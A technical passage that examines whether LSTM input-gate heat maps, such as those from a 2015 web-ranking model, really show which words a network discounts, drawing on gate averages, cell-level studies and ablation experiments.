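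How much a word influences later words depends on the real model's recurrent weights, which the group did not publish. A word's position also limits its influence, since it can only affect the words after it. In the hotel title, "accommodation" has six words after it, "discount" has two and "reservation" has none.

Because of the same connection, a term in the weighted sum can combine information from several words. The candidate at "discount" depends on the six words before it, so its gate scales a mixture of "discount" and the network's representation of "shanghai hotels accommodation hotel in shanghai". Levy's group computed each candidate from the current word alone and found that the model did about as well on most of their tasks. In their simplified version, each term contains only one word's content, although the weights still depend on the neighbouring words. In the 2015 model, both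 the candidates and the weights depend on other words.

### The final output gate

The sentence vector is y(T) = o(T) × tanh(c(T)), so the last word's output gate filters the memory directly, while earlier output gates affect the vector only through the recurrence. When Murdoch and Szlam split an LSTM's output into contributions from each word, they therefore apply the last word's output gate to every contribution.

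A large write to a cell may therefore have little effect on the sentence vector. A word that adds 0.20 to an empty cell contributes only about 0.01 to the vector if the cell's final output gate is 0.05, while a word that adds 0.09 to an empty cell contributes about 0.05 if the final output gate is 0.55. Arras and colleagues make the same general point, that an output gate can mask everything a cell has stored and release it later.

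The last word in the hotel title is "reservation". Its letters enter the formula for the final output gates, so one of the three words that the input gates supposedly keep out also helps determine how much of every other word reaches the output. For example, if the query's vector is again (1, 0), the title's cell states are (0.60, 0.30) and both final output gates are 0.5, the score is 0.879. If the last word instead sets the gates to 0.55 and 0.35, the highest and lowest marks on the scale for the bathtub title's output gates, the score rises by 0.066 to 0.945, even though the word has written nothing to either cell.

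The tanh in the formula also makes each word's share of the output depend on the order in which the words are counted. Because tanh flattens out at large values, two equal writes of 0.8 do not count equally. The first raises tanh(c) from 0 to 0.66, and the second raises it only to 0.92. The effect is minor here, because the scale for the cell states in the bathtub title is marked from −0.2 to 0.3, and tanh barely changes values in that range (tanh(0.3) is 0.29).

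Apart from the recurrence, these factors fit into one expression. For small writes, the direct effect of word t on the score is approximately

Σ_m i_m(t) × g_m(t) × o_m(T) × (1 − tanh²(c_m(T))) × v_m

where m runs over the cells and v is the vector (u_Q − R u_D) / ‖y_D‖ from the cosine's derivative. A picture of the input gates shows the first of the five factors. The equations that Palangi and colleagues give for training the input gate contain the other four, so their program had to compute all of them to train the model.

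Ghaeini, Fern and Tadepalli (2018), in *Interpreting Recurrent and Attention-Based Neural Models*, plot gate values next to such a measure of their effect. Their model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each gate they compute the derivative of the decision's score, which measures how much the score would change if the gate opened slightly more. In the expression above, this derivative is the product of the last four factors and doesn't include the gate's own value. A heat map of gate values therefore can't distinguish a low gate with a large derivative, which is blocking something that would change the score, from a low gate with a derivative near zero, where opening the gate would make little difference.

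### An LSTM designed for explanation

Arras and colleagues list changes to the LSTM that would give each word a well-defined contribution to the memory. They wanted to make outputs easier to trace back to inputs and were not concerned with interpreting gate values, but their list is a useful standard for judging the 2015 model.

| Change | Purpose | Does the 2015 model have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gate always 1 | Early words keep their full weight | Yes |
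| Cells start at zero | Nothing is left over from another text | Yes |
| Candidate always positive | Writes cannot cancel | No |
| Candidate computed from the current word only | Credit goes to that word and not to earlier ones | No |
| Input gate computed from earlier outputs only | The current word acts through its candidate alone | No |
| Output gate computed from earlier outputs only | The same | No |

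The change to the input gate conflicts with how people read the 2015 pictures. In the redesigned cell, Arras and colleagues feed the current word only to the candidate, which a picture of the gate leaves out. A low gate value at "discount" can therefore reflect the earlier words "shanghai hotels", but not the word "discount" itself.

They also suggest starting the input gate with a constant term between −1 and −4, which by itself would hold the gate between 0.27 and 0.02. This is meant to slow the growth of the cell states, which keep growing if every write is positive and nothing erases the memory, and not to discount unimportant words. The writes in the 2015 model can be negative, so its cell states need not keep growing, but it has no forget gate to bring them down when they do. The low gates across the whole bathtub title could partly serve to keep the cell states within a useful range.

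### Different gates, nearly the same writes

Only the product of the gate i and the candidate g enters the memory, so a change in one can offset a change in the other. For example, if the gate is 0.100 and the candidate is tanh(0.2), or 0.197, their product is 0.020. Lowering the constant b_i in the gate's formula by 0.69 reduces the gate to 0.053, and doubling all the weights behind the candidate raises it to tanh(0.4), or 0.380. The product is still 0.020.

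The trade works well at low gate values, where the sigmoid is almost exponential and subtracting 0.69 (the logarithm of 2) from its input nearly halves the gate. It is less accurate at higher values. A gate of 0.5 falls only to 0.33, and the candidate rises from 0.76 (tanh(1)) to 0.96 (tanh(2)), so the write drops from 0.38 to 0.32. The gates in the bathtub title are low enough for the trade to work if the candidates are also small. Two networks could therefore rank pages almost identically while one had gates between 0.10 and 0.22 and the other between about 0.05 and 0.12.

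Changing the constant lowers the gate at every word but keeps the words in the same order within the cell, so this trade alone makes only comparisons between cells or between networks unsafe. The gate and the candidate also have separate weights for every trigram, so training can lower the gate's weights for the trigrams of "discount" and raise the candidate's weights for the same trigrams. This changes the order of the words with little effect on what the cell stores, so comparing "discount" with "hotel" in one row of the heat map is also unsafe. Other words with the same trigrams, such as "discover", which shares "dis", "isc" and "sco", limit how far training can make this trade but don't prevent it.

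Some evidence from trained networks also suggests that good performance does not require any particular pattern of gates. *Towards Binary-Valued Gates for Robust LSTM Training* (2018) compares an ordinary LSTM with one whose training pushes the gates towards 0 or 1, both translating from German to English. Both worked reasonably well, but their gate values were very different. In the ordinary network, the average input gate was sometimes below 0.5 even at a word as meaningful as "wrong", while in the other network it was fairly high at every word. Someone who looked only at the first network might conclude that translation models discount "wrong". The comparison makes it risky to treat a low gate as a sign that the task has no use for the word, though it does not prove that the two networks stored the same things, since they could have translated well in different ways.

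### Document gates and the query

The arguments so far apply to a single query. A title's gate values are the same for every query, but a word's effect on the score depends on the query. Suppose the title has cell states (0.60, 0) and "discount" again adds (0, 0.09) through a gate of 0.10. For the query vector (1, 0), which might stand for "hotels in shanghai", the score falls from 1 to 0.986. For (0.8, 0.6), which might stand for "discount hotels in shanghai", it rises from 0.800 to 0.888. The same gate value accompanies a small loss in one search and a much larger gain in the other, so no single interpretation of it can correctly describe the word's effect in both.

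Palangi and colleagues expect an LSTM to resist two sources of noise in web ranking. First, some words are less important than others, and a network with limited memory should keep the important ones. The gates in the network that reads the title could do this. Second, a word may be important to a document but not "relevant to a given query", and the group wants the network to remember only the words that help to judge relevance for that query. The title network's gates cannot select words this way because the network processes the title without the query.

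The query does influence the title's gates during training. The vector v, which carries the training signal back into the title's network, contains the query's vector, so each of the 200,000 clicked pairs changes the gates in a way that depends on what somebody had typed. The trained gates reflect the sum of these changes. A low gate at "discount" may mean that the word seldom helped identify the clicked title across the training queries. That would be a fact about searches in general, and it would be equally true when someone had typed "discount".

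Murdoch and Szlam's film questions show what a model would need for its gates to depend on the query. Their network first turns the question into a vector and then attaches that vector to every word of the document. As they explain, this adds a term for the question to the formulas for the gates and the candidate. In the notation used for the 2015 model, and without peepholes, the input gate becomes

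i(t) = σ(W_i l(t) + V_i q + U_i y(t−1) + b_i)

where q is the question's vector and V_i its weights. In this model, the gate at the name of a director can be high when the question asks who directed the film and low when it asks for the year. A low value might then really mean that the network is setting the word aside for this question, subject to everything said above about candidates and output gates.

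The model that Ghaeini and colleagues examine has one LSTM that processes each sentence separately and another that runs after the model has matched the two sentences word by word. For "A kid is playing in the garden" and "A kid is taking a nap in the garden", the correct answer is contradiction. The derivatives of the model's decision with respect to the gates were high at "taking" and "in" in the first LSTM, and were concentrated in the second on "nap", the word that creates the contradiction. Each gate value in the first LSTM depends on only one sentence, but the derivatives there can depend on both because the decision does.

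For a two-encoder model, even a correct score for each word of the title would leave something out. If the cell states are small enough to ignore tanh, the numerator of the cosine splits into one term for every pair of words:

y_Q · y_D ≈ Σ_s Σ_t Σ_m [o_Q(T_Q) × i_Q(s) × g_Q(s)]_m × [o_D(T_D) × i_D(t) × g_D(t)]_m

Here s indexes the query words, t the title words and m the cells, while T_Q and T_D are the last words of the query and the title. In the numerator, a title word's gate is always multiplied by what some query word contributed to the same cell. If "discount" contributes 0.045 to a cell of the title and a query word contributes 0.30 to the matching cell of the query, the pair adds 0.0135 to the numerator. If the query word contributes nothing to that cell, the pair adds nothing. But "discount" still lengthens the title's vector in the denominator, so it can lower the score even when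 no query word contributes to the same cells.

*An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (2023) starts from the same fact about models that encode two texts separately and multiply the results. It assigns the score to pairs of words, one from each text, and arranges the values in a matrix. The survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) contrasts this with methods for single-input models, which give one value per input feature. In the exact version of the pair method, which requires adjusting the model first, the matrix entries add up to the predicted similarity. For the hotel title, the matrix would have three values for "discount", one each for "hotels", "in" and "shanghai", and each new query would produce a new set. The gate picture has a single set of 32 values for "discount", one per cell.

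## Average gate values over many sentences

A picture of gate values covers only one text, so low values at "discount" could be peculiar to that title. Averages over thousands of texts can show whether the word usually gets low values, and one study computed such averages for input gates in the same year as the hotel picture.

### Stop words, other words and "not"

Wang and Jiang (2015), in *Learning Natural Language Inference with LSTM*, trained a network for the same task as the model that Ghaeini and colleagues examined. The network labels the relation of one sentence, the hypothesis, to another, the premise, as entailment (the hypothesis follows from the premise), contradiction or neutral. They used a public collection of labelled pairs, about 549,000 for training and 9,824 for testing. They plotted the gates of a version with 150 cells, and a network of that size labelled 85.7% of the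 test pairs correctly.

The network contains three LSTMs. Two of them process the premise and the hypothesis separately. The third, which Wang and Jiang call the match-LSTM, goes through the hypothesis again, and its input at word k is

m(k) = [a(k); h(k)]

Here h(k) is the hypothesis LSTM's output at word k, and a(k) is an average of the premise LSTM's outputs, weighted most heavily toward the premise words that the network aligns with word k. With the premise "A dog jumping for a Frisbee in the snow" and a hypothesis about a cat washing its face, "cat" aligns strongly with "dog". In the input gate's formula, m(k) replaces the word's vector.

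Because m(k) holds information from both sentences, the gate value at "cat" can differ depending on whether the premise is about a dog or a cat. Wang and Jiang therefore interpret a low gate value as a sign that the comparison at this word matters little. The title network of the 2015 ranking model never receives the query, so its gates cannot be interpreted this way.

In three example pairs, they saw lower input gates at stop words (very common words such as articles and prepositions) than at nouns and verbs. They then checked this with averages:

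| Words in the hypothesis | Mean input gate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | 0.287 | 0.084 |
| Other words | 0.347 | 0.116 |
| "not" | 0.444 | 0.104 |

On average, the gates let through 29% of the candidate for stop words and 35% for other words. The difference is in the expected direction, but at 0.060 it is smaller than either standard deviation. Wang and Jiang do not specify whether the standard deviations describe the spread from word to word. If they do, and the values are roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen stop word would have a higher gate value than a randomly chosen other word about one time in three. Inferring that a word is unimportant from a single column of low gate values would therefore be risky, even in this network.

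Although "not" is a stop word, it can determine whether two sentences contradict each other, and its average gate value is well above those of the other words. A network that simply closed its gates at short grammatical words would not produce this difference.

Wang and Jiang also averaged the forget gates for each label. The means were 0.446 for entailment, 0.507 for neutral and 0.536 for contradiction, with standard deviations between 0.12 and 0.17. Wang and Jiang suggest that the network forgets good matches, retains mismatches, and predicts entailment if no mismatch is left at the end. These averages come closer to testing whether gates respond to the match, because they group pairs by how the two sentences relate. But hypotheses that contradict a premise may also use different words from those that follow from it, and the gates could be responding to those words. Averaging over the same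 hypotheses with different premises would separate the two explanations.

When the forget gate is 0.446, less than 2% of what the LSTM writes to its cell for one word remains after five more words. Forget gates this low also limit what can be inferred about the final decision from the input-gate averages.

### How often gates are nearly open or nearly shut

A mean gate value of 0.3 could come from gates that are all near 0.3, or from a mixture in which 30% are open and 70% are shut. *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei, 2015) distinguishes these cases with a different statistic. It calls a gate left-saturated when its value is below 0.1 and right-saturated when it is above 0.9, and reports the fraction of the time that each gate is in each state.

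They trained their networks to predict the next character of a text, on *War and Peace* (about 3.3 million characters) and on the Linux kernel's source code (about 6.2 million). Some of the networks were LSTMs and others were gated recurrent units (GRUs), a simpler design without a separate memory cell. In a GRU, an update gate mixes the old state with a new candidate, and a reset gate controls how much of the old state goes into that candidate.

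Karpathy and colleagues found that several forget gates in the LSTM were nearly fully open almost all the time, so the cells with these gates kept what they held over long stretches of text. No forget gate was consistently shut, and no output gate was always open or always shut. In a three-layer network, the gates in the second and third layers were often close to fully open or fully shut, while those in the first layer were mostly in between. This difference between layers appeared in all their models, and they could not explain it.

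They also plotted the input gates but reported no separate finding about them. Only the contrast between layers seems to apply to input gates. The statistic describes a cell over a whole text, so it cannot show at which characters the gate was shut. By their definition, few if any input gates were shut for the bathtub title, because its colour scale runs from 0.10 to 0.22.

Later measurements differ on how binary input gates are. *Towards Binary-Valued Gates for Robust LSTM Training* includes a histogram of gate values from 10,000 sentence pairs, taken from the first decoder layer of an ordinary translation LSTM. The input gates spread fairly evenly over the range, without a clear peak at either end. In *How LSTM Encodes Syntax*, Shibata, Uchiumi and Mochihashi (2020) found that almost all input gates were close to 0 or 1 in a one-layer network that predicts the next word of newspaper text.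 Its candidates were close to −1 or 1, so a typical write to the cell was about −1, 0 or 1.

In a network like that of Shibata and colleagues, the input gate almost entirely determines the size of a write, because the candidate is almost always near its maximum magnitude. Someone reading a picture of gate values would need to know whether the network behaves this way, and they can't tell from a mean over cells.

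In a small GRU examined in *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure* (2017), several cells had reset gates that were shut much of the time, so their candidate activations depended almost entirely on the current input.

### Averages by word class and position

Other researchers have grouped gate values by type of word or position in the sequence. *Inducing Grammars with and for Neural Machine Translation* (2018) examines a gate that controls how much information about the source sentence's grammar reaches a translation network's decoder. The study computes the length of the vector of gate values before each German word is produced. This length was greatest before verbs, next greatest before nouns, and lower before function words such as articles and prepositions. The study also counts how often each part of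 speech has the highest value in a sentence and compares that with how common it is. Nouns are often the most common, but verbs have the highest value disproportionately often. A count of suppressed words in page titles would need the same correction for frequency, because a part of speech can top the list merely by being common.

*Towards Binary-Valued Gates for Robust LSTM Training* trains a translation network with its gates pushed towards binary values. In this network, the grammatical pattern appears in the forget gates. Most words with low forget-gate values in sampled sentences were function words, punctuation or clause boundaries. The input gates stay high at every word, yet the network translated slightly better than the ordinary one, scoring 31.95 against 31.00 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

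Speech allows a more objective check, because researchers can mark the boundaries between phonemes (the separate sounds of a language) independently of the gate values. Wang, Chung and Lee (2017), in *Gate Activation Signal Analysis for Gated Recurrent Neural Networks*, found that gate values over time correlate strongly with these boundaries. They also divided speech into phonemes better with the gate signals than with standard approaches. These results are good evidence that the gates carry information about the boundaries.

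An average gate value is not evidence that the gates caused the network's output. In *Investigating gated recurrent neural networks for speech synthesis* (2016), the average over 256 forget gates peaks at phoneme boundaries, but the network's input already marks those boundaries, so the sound would probably change there whatever the forget gates did. Similarly, stop words differ from other words in their candidate values and in how they align with the premise, as well as in their gates. If "the" has little effect on the output of Wang and Jiang's network, the average cannot show that the lower input gate is the reason.

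A class of words can have a low average gate value and still be important. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018) reports that removing function words from a language model's recent context raises its loss by about 15%, although removing content words raises it more.

### Word frequency

Stop words are among the most common words in any text, so a difference between stop words and other words may really be a difference between common and rare ones. Balazs and Matsuo (2019), in *Gating Mechanisms for Combining Character and Word-level Word Representations*, show how closely a gate can follow frequency. Their gate is not an LSTM input gate. It combines two vectors for the same word, one computed from its letters and one stored for the word as a whole:

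word vector = g × (letter-based vector) + (1 − g) × (stored vector)

The average value of g ranged from 0.26 to 0.56 and was higher for rarer words. Balazs and Matsuo suggest that the network relies more on letters when a word is too rare in the training data for it to learn a good stored vector. Here the gate reflects the quality of the available information, and a high value does not mean the word is important.

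Something similar could affect Wang and Jiang's averages. About 4,100 of the roughly 37,000 distinct words in their collection had no ready-made vector, so they used the average vector of the surrounding words instead. Such words are mostly rare, so nearly all of them would fall among the "other words", and their gate values may partly reflect the substitute vectors.

In *Sparsity Emerges Naturally in Neural Language Models*, Saphra and Lopez (2019) point out that two earlier comparisons of content words and function words did not control for word frequency. Saphra and Lopez instead sorted each class by frequency and took 120 words from each, choosing ranges with a similar average frequency. The same procedure would work for gates. A fair test of the word "discount" would compare its average gate value with those of words that occur about as often in page titles.

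This matching is harder because the ranking model receives letter trigrams instead of whole words. Two words could occur equally often even though the trigrams of one appeared far more often in training than those of the other.

### Averaging over cells with different jobs

Wang and Jiang's means combine values from 150 cells, and readers of the ranking pictures usually combine 32. A made-up ranking model with 32 cells shows how combining cells can go wrong.

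Suppose the query's vector is 0.5 in four cells and zero in the other 28. Before the last word of the title, every cell's state is 0.20. The candidate is 0.5 in every cell, and the final output gates are all equal. The three possible last words below all have a mean input gate of 0.20.

| Input gates at the next word | Mean gate | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 in all 32 cells | 0.20 | 0.354 | 0.354 |
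| 0.90 in the query's four cells, 0.10 in the other 28 | 0.20 | 0.354 | 0.662 |
| 0.90 in four other cells, 0.10 in the remaining 28 | 0.20 | 0.354 | 0.283 |

The first word lengthens the title's vector without changing its direction, so the score stays the same. The second adds most where the query's values are large, and the score nearly doubles. The third adds most where the query's values are zero, and the score falls. Only the second and third words change the score, but in a heat map they would look more suppressed than the first, because 28 of their 32 squares have the lower value of 0.10.

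The length of the gate vector, the measure used in the translation study, would distinguish the first word (1.13) from the other two (1.88 each), but not the second from the third, because that distinction depends on the query.

Cells in real networks can specialize in this way. Karpathy and colleagues found one cell that tracked the length of a line and others that were active inside quotation marks. Murdoch and Szlam caution that most cells are harder to interpret, and that their activations often do not show which inputs matter for a particular output.

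Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) provide a more exact case in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*. They studied a next-word prediction network with two layers of 650 cells. In a sentence such as "the boys near the car greet the guy", the network has to retain the plural number of the subject despite the singular noun just before the verb. Two of the 1,300 cells proved crucial for this, one for singular subjects and the other for plural ones.

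Lakretz and colleagues found the singular and plural cells by fixing each cell's activation at zero in turn and measuring how often the network still gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. Without the plural cell, accuracy on sentences with a plural subject and a singular noun between the subject and verb fell from 92.0% to 48.0%. Without the singular cell, accuracy on sentences with a singular subject and a plural noun in between fell from 87.2% to 54.2%.

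They then averaged the gates of each of these cells separately over the 600 sentences of each type. The singular cell's input gate opens at a singular subject and is nearly shut at the noun that could interfere. It stays low at a plural subject. The plural cell shows the reverse pattern. If one gate in a layer of 650 goes from 0 to 1, the mean over the layer rises by only about 0.0015. Nobody would notice that rise against a spread like the 0.1 in Wang and Jiang's averages.

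*Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) repeats the search in 20 language models with the same settings. Each model had at least one cell whose removal alone significantly reduced accuracy on this task.

For the ranking model, the equivalent would be 32 separate averages for "discount", one per cell, over all the titles that contain the word.

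## Experiments that remove, replace or force the gates

Averages show how the gates behave in a working network, but not how much the network depends on them. To measure that dependence, researchers change the gates and see how much performance drops. Most of these experiments change the design and train a new network from scratch, which shows whether a network can learn the task without a certain part. A few alter an already trained network without retraining it, to test whether that network relies on the part.

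### Levy's four ablations

Researchers call the removal of part of a model an ablation. Levy and colleagues regard an LSTM as two networks in one. The candidate's formula is a plain recurrent network, because it combines the current word with the previous output. The gates and the cell then form a weighted sum of the candidates. Four ablations separate these parts:

- **No gates.** Only the plain recurrent network remains. The cell disappears along with the gates.
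- **Context-free candidate.** The candidate becomes W_g l(t), which depends on the current word alone. The gates still depend on the previous output.
- **Context-free candidate, no output gate.** The output is simply tanh(c(t)).
- **Context-free candidate and gates.** The gates also depend on the current word alone, so the only link from one word to the next is the cell state.

Levy's group tested the ablated networks on language modelling (predicting the next word, with a medium and a large network), question answering (with two systems, BiDAF and DrQA), grammatical parsing and English-to-German translation. The language modelling score is perplexity. A perplexity of 80 means the network is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 80 equally likely words, so lower is better. Higher is better for all the other scores.

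| Network | Perplexity, medium | Perplexity, large | BiDAF, F1 | DrQA, F1 | Parsing, labelled accuracy | Translation, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full LSTM | 83.9 | 78.8 | 77.5 | 78.2 | 88.05 | 38.19 |
| Context-free candidate | 80.5 | 76.0 | 78.2 | 77.2 | 88.49 | 37.84 |
| Context-free candidate, no output gate | 81.6 | 78.5 | 77.2 | 77.9 | 88.31 | 38.36 |
| Context-free candidate and gates | 83.3 | 82.9 | 76.6 | 77.2 | 87.96 | 36.98 |
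| No gates | 140.9 | 126.1 | 73.3 | 66.5 | 84.61 | 26.52 |

Removing the gates raises the medium language model's perplexity by two thirds and lowers the translation score by almost 12 BLEU points. Computing the candidate without context makes little difference, and both language models improve. Levy's group kept the training settings that earlier researchers had tuned for the full LSTM, so the simplified networks match it without being tuned themselves. Those settings may also exaggerate the losses of the network without gates. The group made only one change, lowering the learning rate of the gateless translation network because its training had become unstable.

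These results suggest that the gates and the cell account for most of an LSTM's handling of context, which is a good reason to study them. They do not show that the input gate alone identifies the words a network discounts, because the gateless network lacks three gates and the cell at once, and none of the four ablations removes only the input gate. Levy's group considers the additive link from one cell state to the next to be the most important part of an LSTM.

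The context-free candidate also has no tanh, so the gate value no longer limits how much can be written to the cell. The change makes each term of the sum easier to attribute to one word but the input gate less informative on its own.

In the network with context-free gates, a word has the same input-gate values wherever it occurs, so "discount" would have the same values in every title. This network matches the full LSTM in parsing and in the medium language model, but not in the large language model or in translation. Surrounding words still matter, because each later word's forget gates determine how much of the earlier words survives.

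The 2015 ranking model has no forget gates, so the same simplification would damage it more. Each word would add a fixed amount to each cell, so the cell states at the end of a title would be the same for any order of its words. Only the last word's output gates could still reflect the order. The model's ability to use word order therefore depends mostly on the previous output that enters its gates and candidates, which is the connection Levy's group found it could often remove.

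The plain recurrent network that Palangi's group trained for comparison also ranked pages less well than the LSTM, but this result does not show which gate caused the difference.

*RUDDER* (2018) describes an LSTM that divides a delayed reward among the earlier steps that led to it. In one version, the forget and output gates always equal 1, and the input gate does not receive the current input, as in the redesigned cell of Arras and colleagues. A low input gate therefore reflects what came before, whereas in Levy's network, which has context-free gates, it reflects only the current word. In an ordinary LSTM, a low gate can reflect either, and a picture of the gates does not show which.

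### Removing only the input gate

In *LSTM: A Search Space Odyssey*, Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015) compared a standard LSTM with eight variants, each with one component changed. They used three tasks: labelling short slices of speech with one of 61 sounds, converting pen movements into characters, and predicting the next step of Bach chorales. They trained each of the nine models 200 times per task with randomly chosen settings, for 5,400 runs in all, then compared the best 10% of each variant's runs with the standard LSTM's best 10%.

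| Variant | Change | Speech | Handwriting | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No input gate | i = 1 | Worse | Worse | No significant difference |
| No forget gate | f = 1 | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| No output gate | o = 1 | Worse | Worse | No significant difference |
| Tied gates | f = 1 − i | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |

No variant was significantly better than the standard LSTM on average, although the best single run on each task came from a variant. On speech, the network with tied gates had an error rate of 29.6%. On handwriting, a network without peepholes had a character error rate of 9.26%. On music, a network without the tanh in its candidate had a log-likelihood of −8.38. Greff and colleagues offer these numbers only as a rough guide.

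On music, the networks without an input gate did slightly better on average, though the difference could be due to chance. Greff and colleagues expect the same to hold for similar problems such as language modelling, and consider the input gate crucial mainly for continuous data such as sound and pen movements. They did not test this on text. If they are right, a network that processes words may do well without an input gate, and it would then have no input-gate activations to plot.

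The loss from removing the forget gate may not count against the 2015 ranking model. The hotel title has only nine words, so the model has much less to forget than it would with the speech recordings, which averaged 304 steps, or the chorales, which averaged 61.

A gate's importance also depends on how one measures performance. Qian, Qiu and Huang (2016), in *Bridging LSTM Architecture and the Neural Dynamics during Reading*, fixed each type of gate at 1 in turn and retrained a small language model. The training text was the Harry Potter novel from which eight people had read a chapter in a brain scanner. They then used the network's internal values to predict the scans. Predictions became worse without input gates and much worse without output gates, but seemed to improve without forget gates, which Greff's group found essential on every task.

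### Tying the input gate to the forget gate

With tied gates, the cell's rule becomes

c(t) = (1 − i(t)) × c(t−1) + i(t) × g(t)

A tied gate with a value of 0.1 lets in a tenth of the new candidate and keeps nine tenths of the old state. The value may be low because the new word is useless or because the old state is worth keeping. For example, at "accommodation" in the hotel title, the gate might close to preserve what the cell stored from "shanghai hotels".

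As Levy's group points out, tying the gates also turns the weighted sum into a weighted average, so a wide-open input gate at one word reduces the weight of every earlier word. If the input gate is 0.5 at each of three words, their final weights are 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, but a heat map of the input gate would show three equal squares.

Tying the gates has a similarly small effect on language models. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2017) compares independent gates, tied gates and a third arrangement that caps the input gate at 1 minus the forget gate, and finds only slight differences in performance. In the third arrangement, a plot of the input gate before capping can be misleading. If the network computes an input gate of 0.60 and a forget gate of 0.95, the cap reduces the input gate to 0.05.

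van der Westhuizen and Lasenby (2018), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate*, went further and removed the output gate and the final tanh as well, leaving a single gate. They classified images of handwritten digits from a sequence of pixels. Their network was correct for 99% of images, compared with 98.5% for the standard LSTM, and for 92.5% compared with 91% when the pixels were in scrambled order. These sequences have 784 steps, so the result is better evidence about long memory than about picking out words in a title.

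Their initialization method can also make input gates low. It was developed for the ordinary LSTM, where it sets the gates' biases according to how long each cell should remember. A cell meant to remember for 784 steps starts with an input gate of about 1/784, or 0.0013, whatever the input. Training can change this, but anyone plotting the gates of such a network should first check their starting values. The input gates in the 2015 ranking model must have started near 0.5, so initialization does not explain their low values.

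### How a network discounts a word without an input gate

If the input gate always equals 1, the LSTM adds the whole candidate to its cell state. The network can still discount a word by giving it a candidate near zero, but the gate activations would not show this.

A network's performance without an input gate therefore does not show whether the task requires discounting. Poor performance could come from losing something else the gate does, such as combining the current word and the context by multiplication. The candidate instead adds their contributions before applying tanh.

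For example, suppose one word contributes 1 to the candidate's input and another contributes −1. In a context where both words matter, their candidates are tanh(1) = 0.76 and tanh(−1) = −0.76. If the network should disregard both words in another context, an input gate near zero can do this. Without the gate, the context can only add the same amount to both inputs. Adding −1 brings the first candidate to tanh(0) = 0, but it moves the second further from zero, to tanh(−2) = −0.96.

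A single cell without an input gate cannot discount both words in this way, though a larger network might do so with several cells. This could be one reason for the worse results on speech and handwriting, but Greff's group did not test this.

### Forcing the gate open for chosen words

All of these variants treat every word alike. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *SIFTER*, instead force the input gate open only at words they consider useful for the task. They worry that an LSTM may not take in enough of the words that reveal the sentiment of a sentence. For a word in their chosen set, the cell's rule becomes

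c(t) = f(t) × c(t−1) + g(t)

The gate works as usual for every other word. They describe the set as words with positive and negative meanings, but do not list the words or say how many there are.

They tested the method on a public collection of sentences from film reviews, which the network classifies as positive or negative. The collection has 67,349 training examples and 1,821 test sentences. Average accuracy over five runs was 84.97% for the ordinary LSTM (standard deviation 0.38 points) and 85.37% with the method (0.31 points).

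The 0.40-point gain amounts to about seven more correct sentences. A standard t-test on these averages gives a p-value of about 0.1, so the difference could easily be chance. Yu and colleagues also say in one passage that they chose the model's settings on the development set, and in another that they used the test set. Using the test set would make the reported accuracies too high for both networks.

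Even a larger gain would not isolate the effect of the input gate. Yu and colleagues trained the network with the input gates forced open, so the candidates, forget gates and output gates could all adapt. The network could still discount a word on the list by giving it a small candidate or by forgetting it soon afterwards.

The list also brings in outside knowledge of which words express sentiment. Giving an ordinary LSTM the same list as an extra input could separate this knowledge from the effect of opening the gates. Another control would be to open the gates at random words about as common as those on the list. Yu and colleagues compare their network only with the ordinary LSTM, and they give no gate values for it, so its gates may already have been fairly open at words such as "happy".

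### Altering a network after training

Retraining lets the rest of the network compensate for a change, so it cannot show what the original network relied on. *Towards Binary-Valued Gates for Robust LSTM Training* provides both kinds of evidence for the same translation task. The evidence from retraining is a network with nearly binary gates that translates well even though its input gates stay high at every word.

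The study also altered the gates of this network and the ordinary LSTM after training. It rounded every weight in the formulas for the input and forget gates to one of five values: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. The ordinary network's score fell from 31.00 to 21.97 BLEU, while the score of the network with nearly binary gates fell only from 31.95 to 31.44. The ordinary network therefore depended heavily on the exact settings of its gates, although a network trained differently did not need such precision. Because the rounding also changed the forget gates, the loss cannot be attributed to the input gates.

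A language model in the same study was far less sensitive to rounding. With weights limited to multiples of 0.2 between −0.4 and 0.4, the ordinary network's perplexity rose only from 52.8 to 53.6. Trained networks seem to rely on precise gates more for some tasks than for others, though the rounding was also finer for the language model.

According to the study, the ordinary network translates poorly partly because its input gates are low at words such as "wrong", so these words never enter the memory. Palangi's group made the same inference about "discount". A direct test would be to open the gates at "wrong" in the trained network and see whether the translation improves, but rounding all the weights does not do this.

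Lakretz and colleagues made more precise changes by setting single cells to zero in a trained language model. Because the other weights stayed the same, the drop in accuracy to roughly chance level shows that this network was using the two number cells to choose the verb. A retrained network might have used other cells.

The effect of removing a cell depended on the test sentences. Removing either cell changed accuracy by less than 10 points on simple sentences such as "the boy greets the guy". On a set of natural sentences, removing the plural cell reduced accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, while removing the singular cell had no comparable effect. If Lakretz and colleagues had tested only natural sentences, they might have missed the singular cell's role.

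The model still handles simple sentences because other cells also carry the subject's number. Lakretz and colleagues identified ten that register only whether the latest noun is singular or plural. Removing these ten together reduced accuracy on the easier sentences significantly more than removing random sets of ten cells, of which they tested 1,000. This comparison matters because removing any ten cells may do some damage.

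Because of these cells, a closed input gate in one cell does not show that the whole network has ignored a word. In "the boys near the car greet the guy", the input gate of the plural cell, the most important cell for the verb, is nearly shut at "car", but the ten other cells still encode "car" as singular. Lakretz and colleagues suspect that interference from these ten cells explains some of the network's mistakes, since the two number cells almost always encode the correct number even when the network produces the wrong verb.

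They also traced what closes the input gates. Another cell stays active from the subject to the verb, and its connections, which are exceptionally strong compared with those from other cells, push the number cells' input gates towards 0 and their forget gates towards 1. The input gates thus seem to close at "car" because the verb has not yet appeared, not because "car" is an uninformative word. A low input-gate activation at "accommodation" could have a similar cause.

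Setting a cell to zero removes its input gate, candidate, forget gate and output gate together, so even this experiment does not isolate the input gate. Isolating it would require clamping, which means holding the gate at a chosen value for one word in the trained network and letting the network compute everything else as usual.

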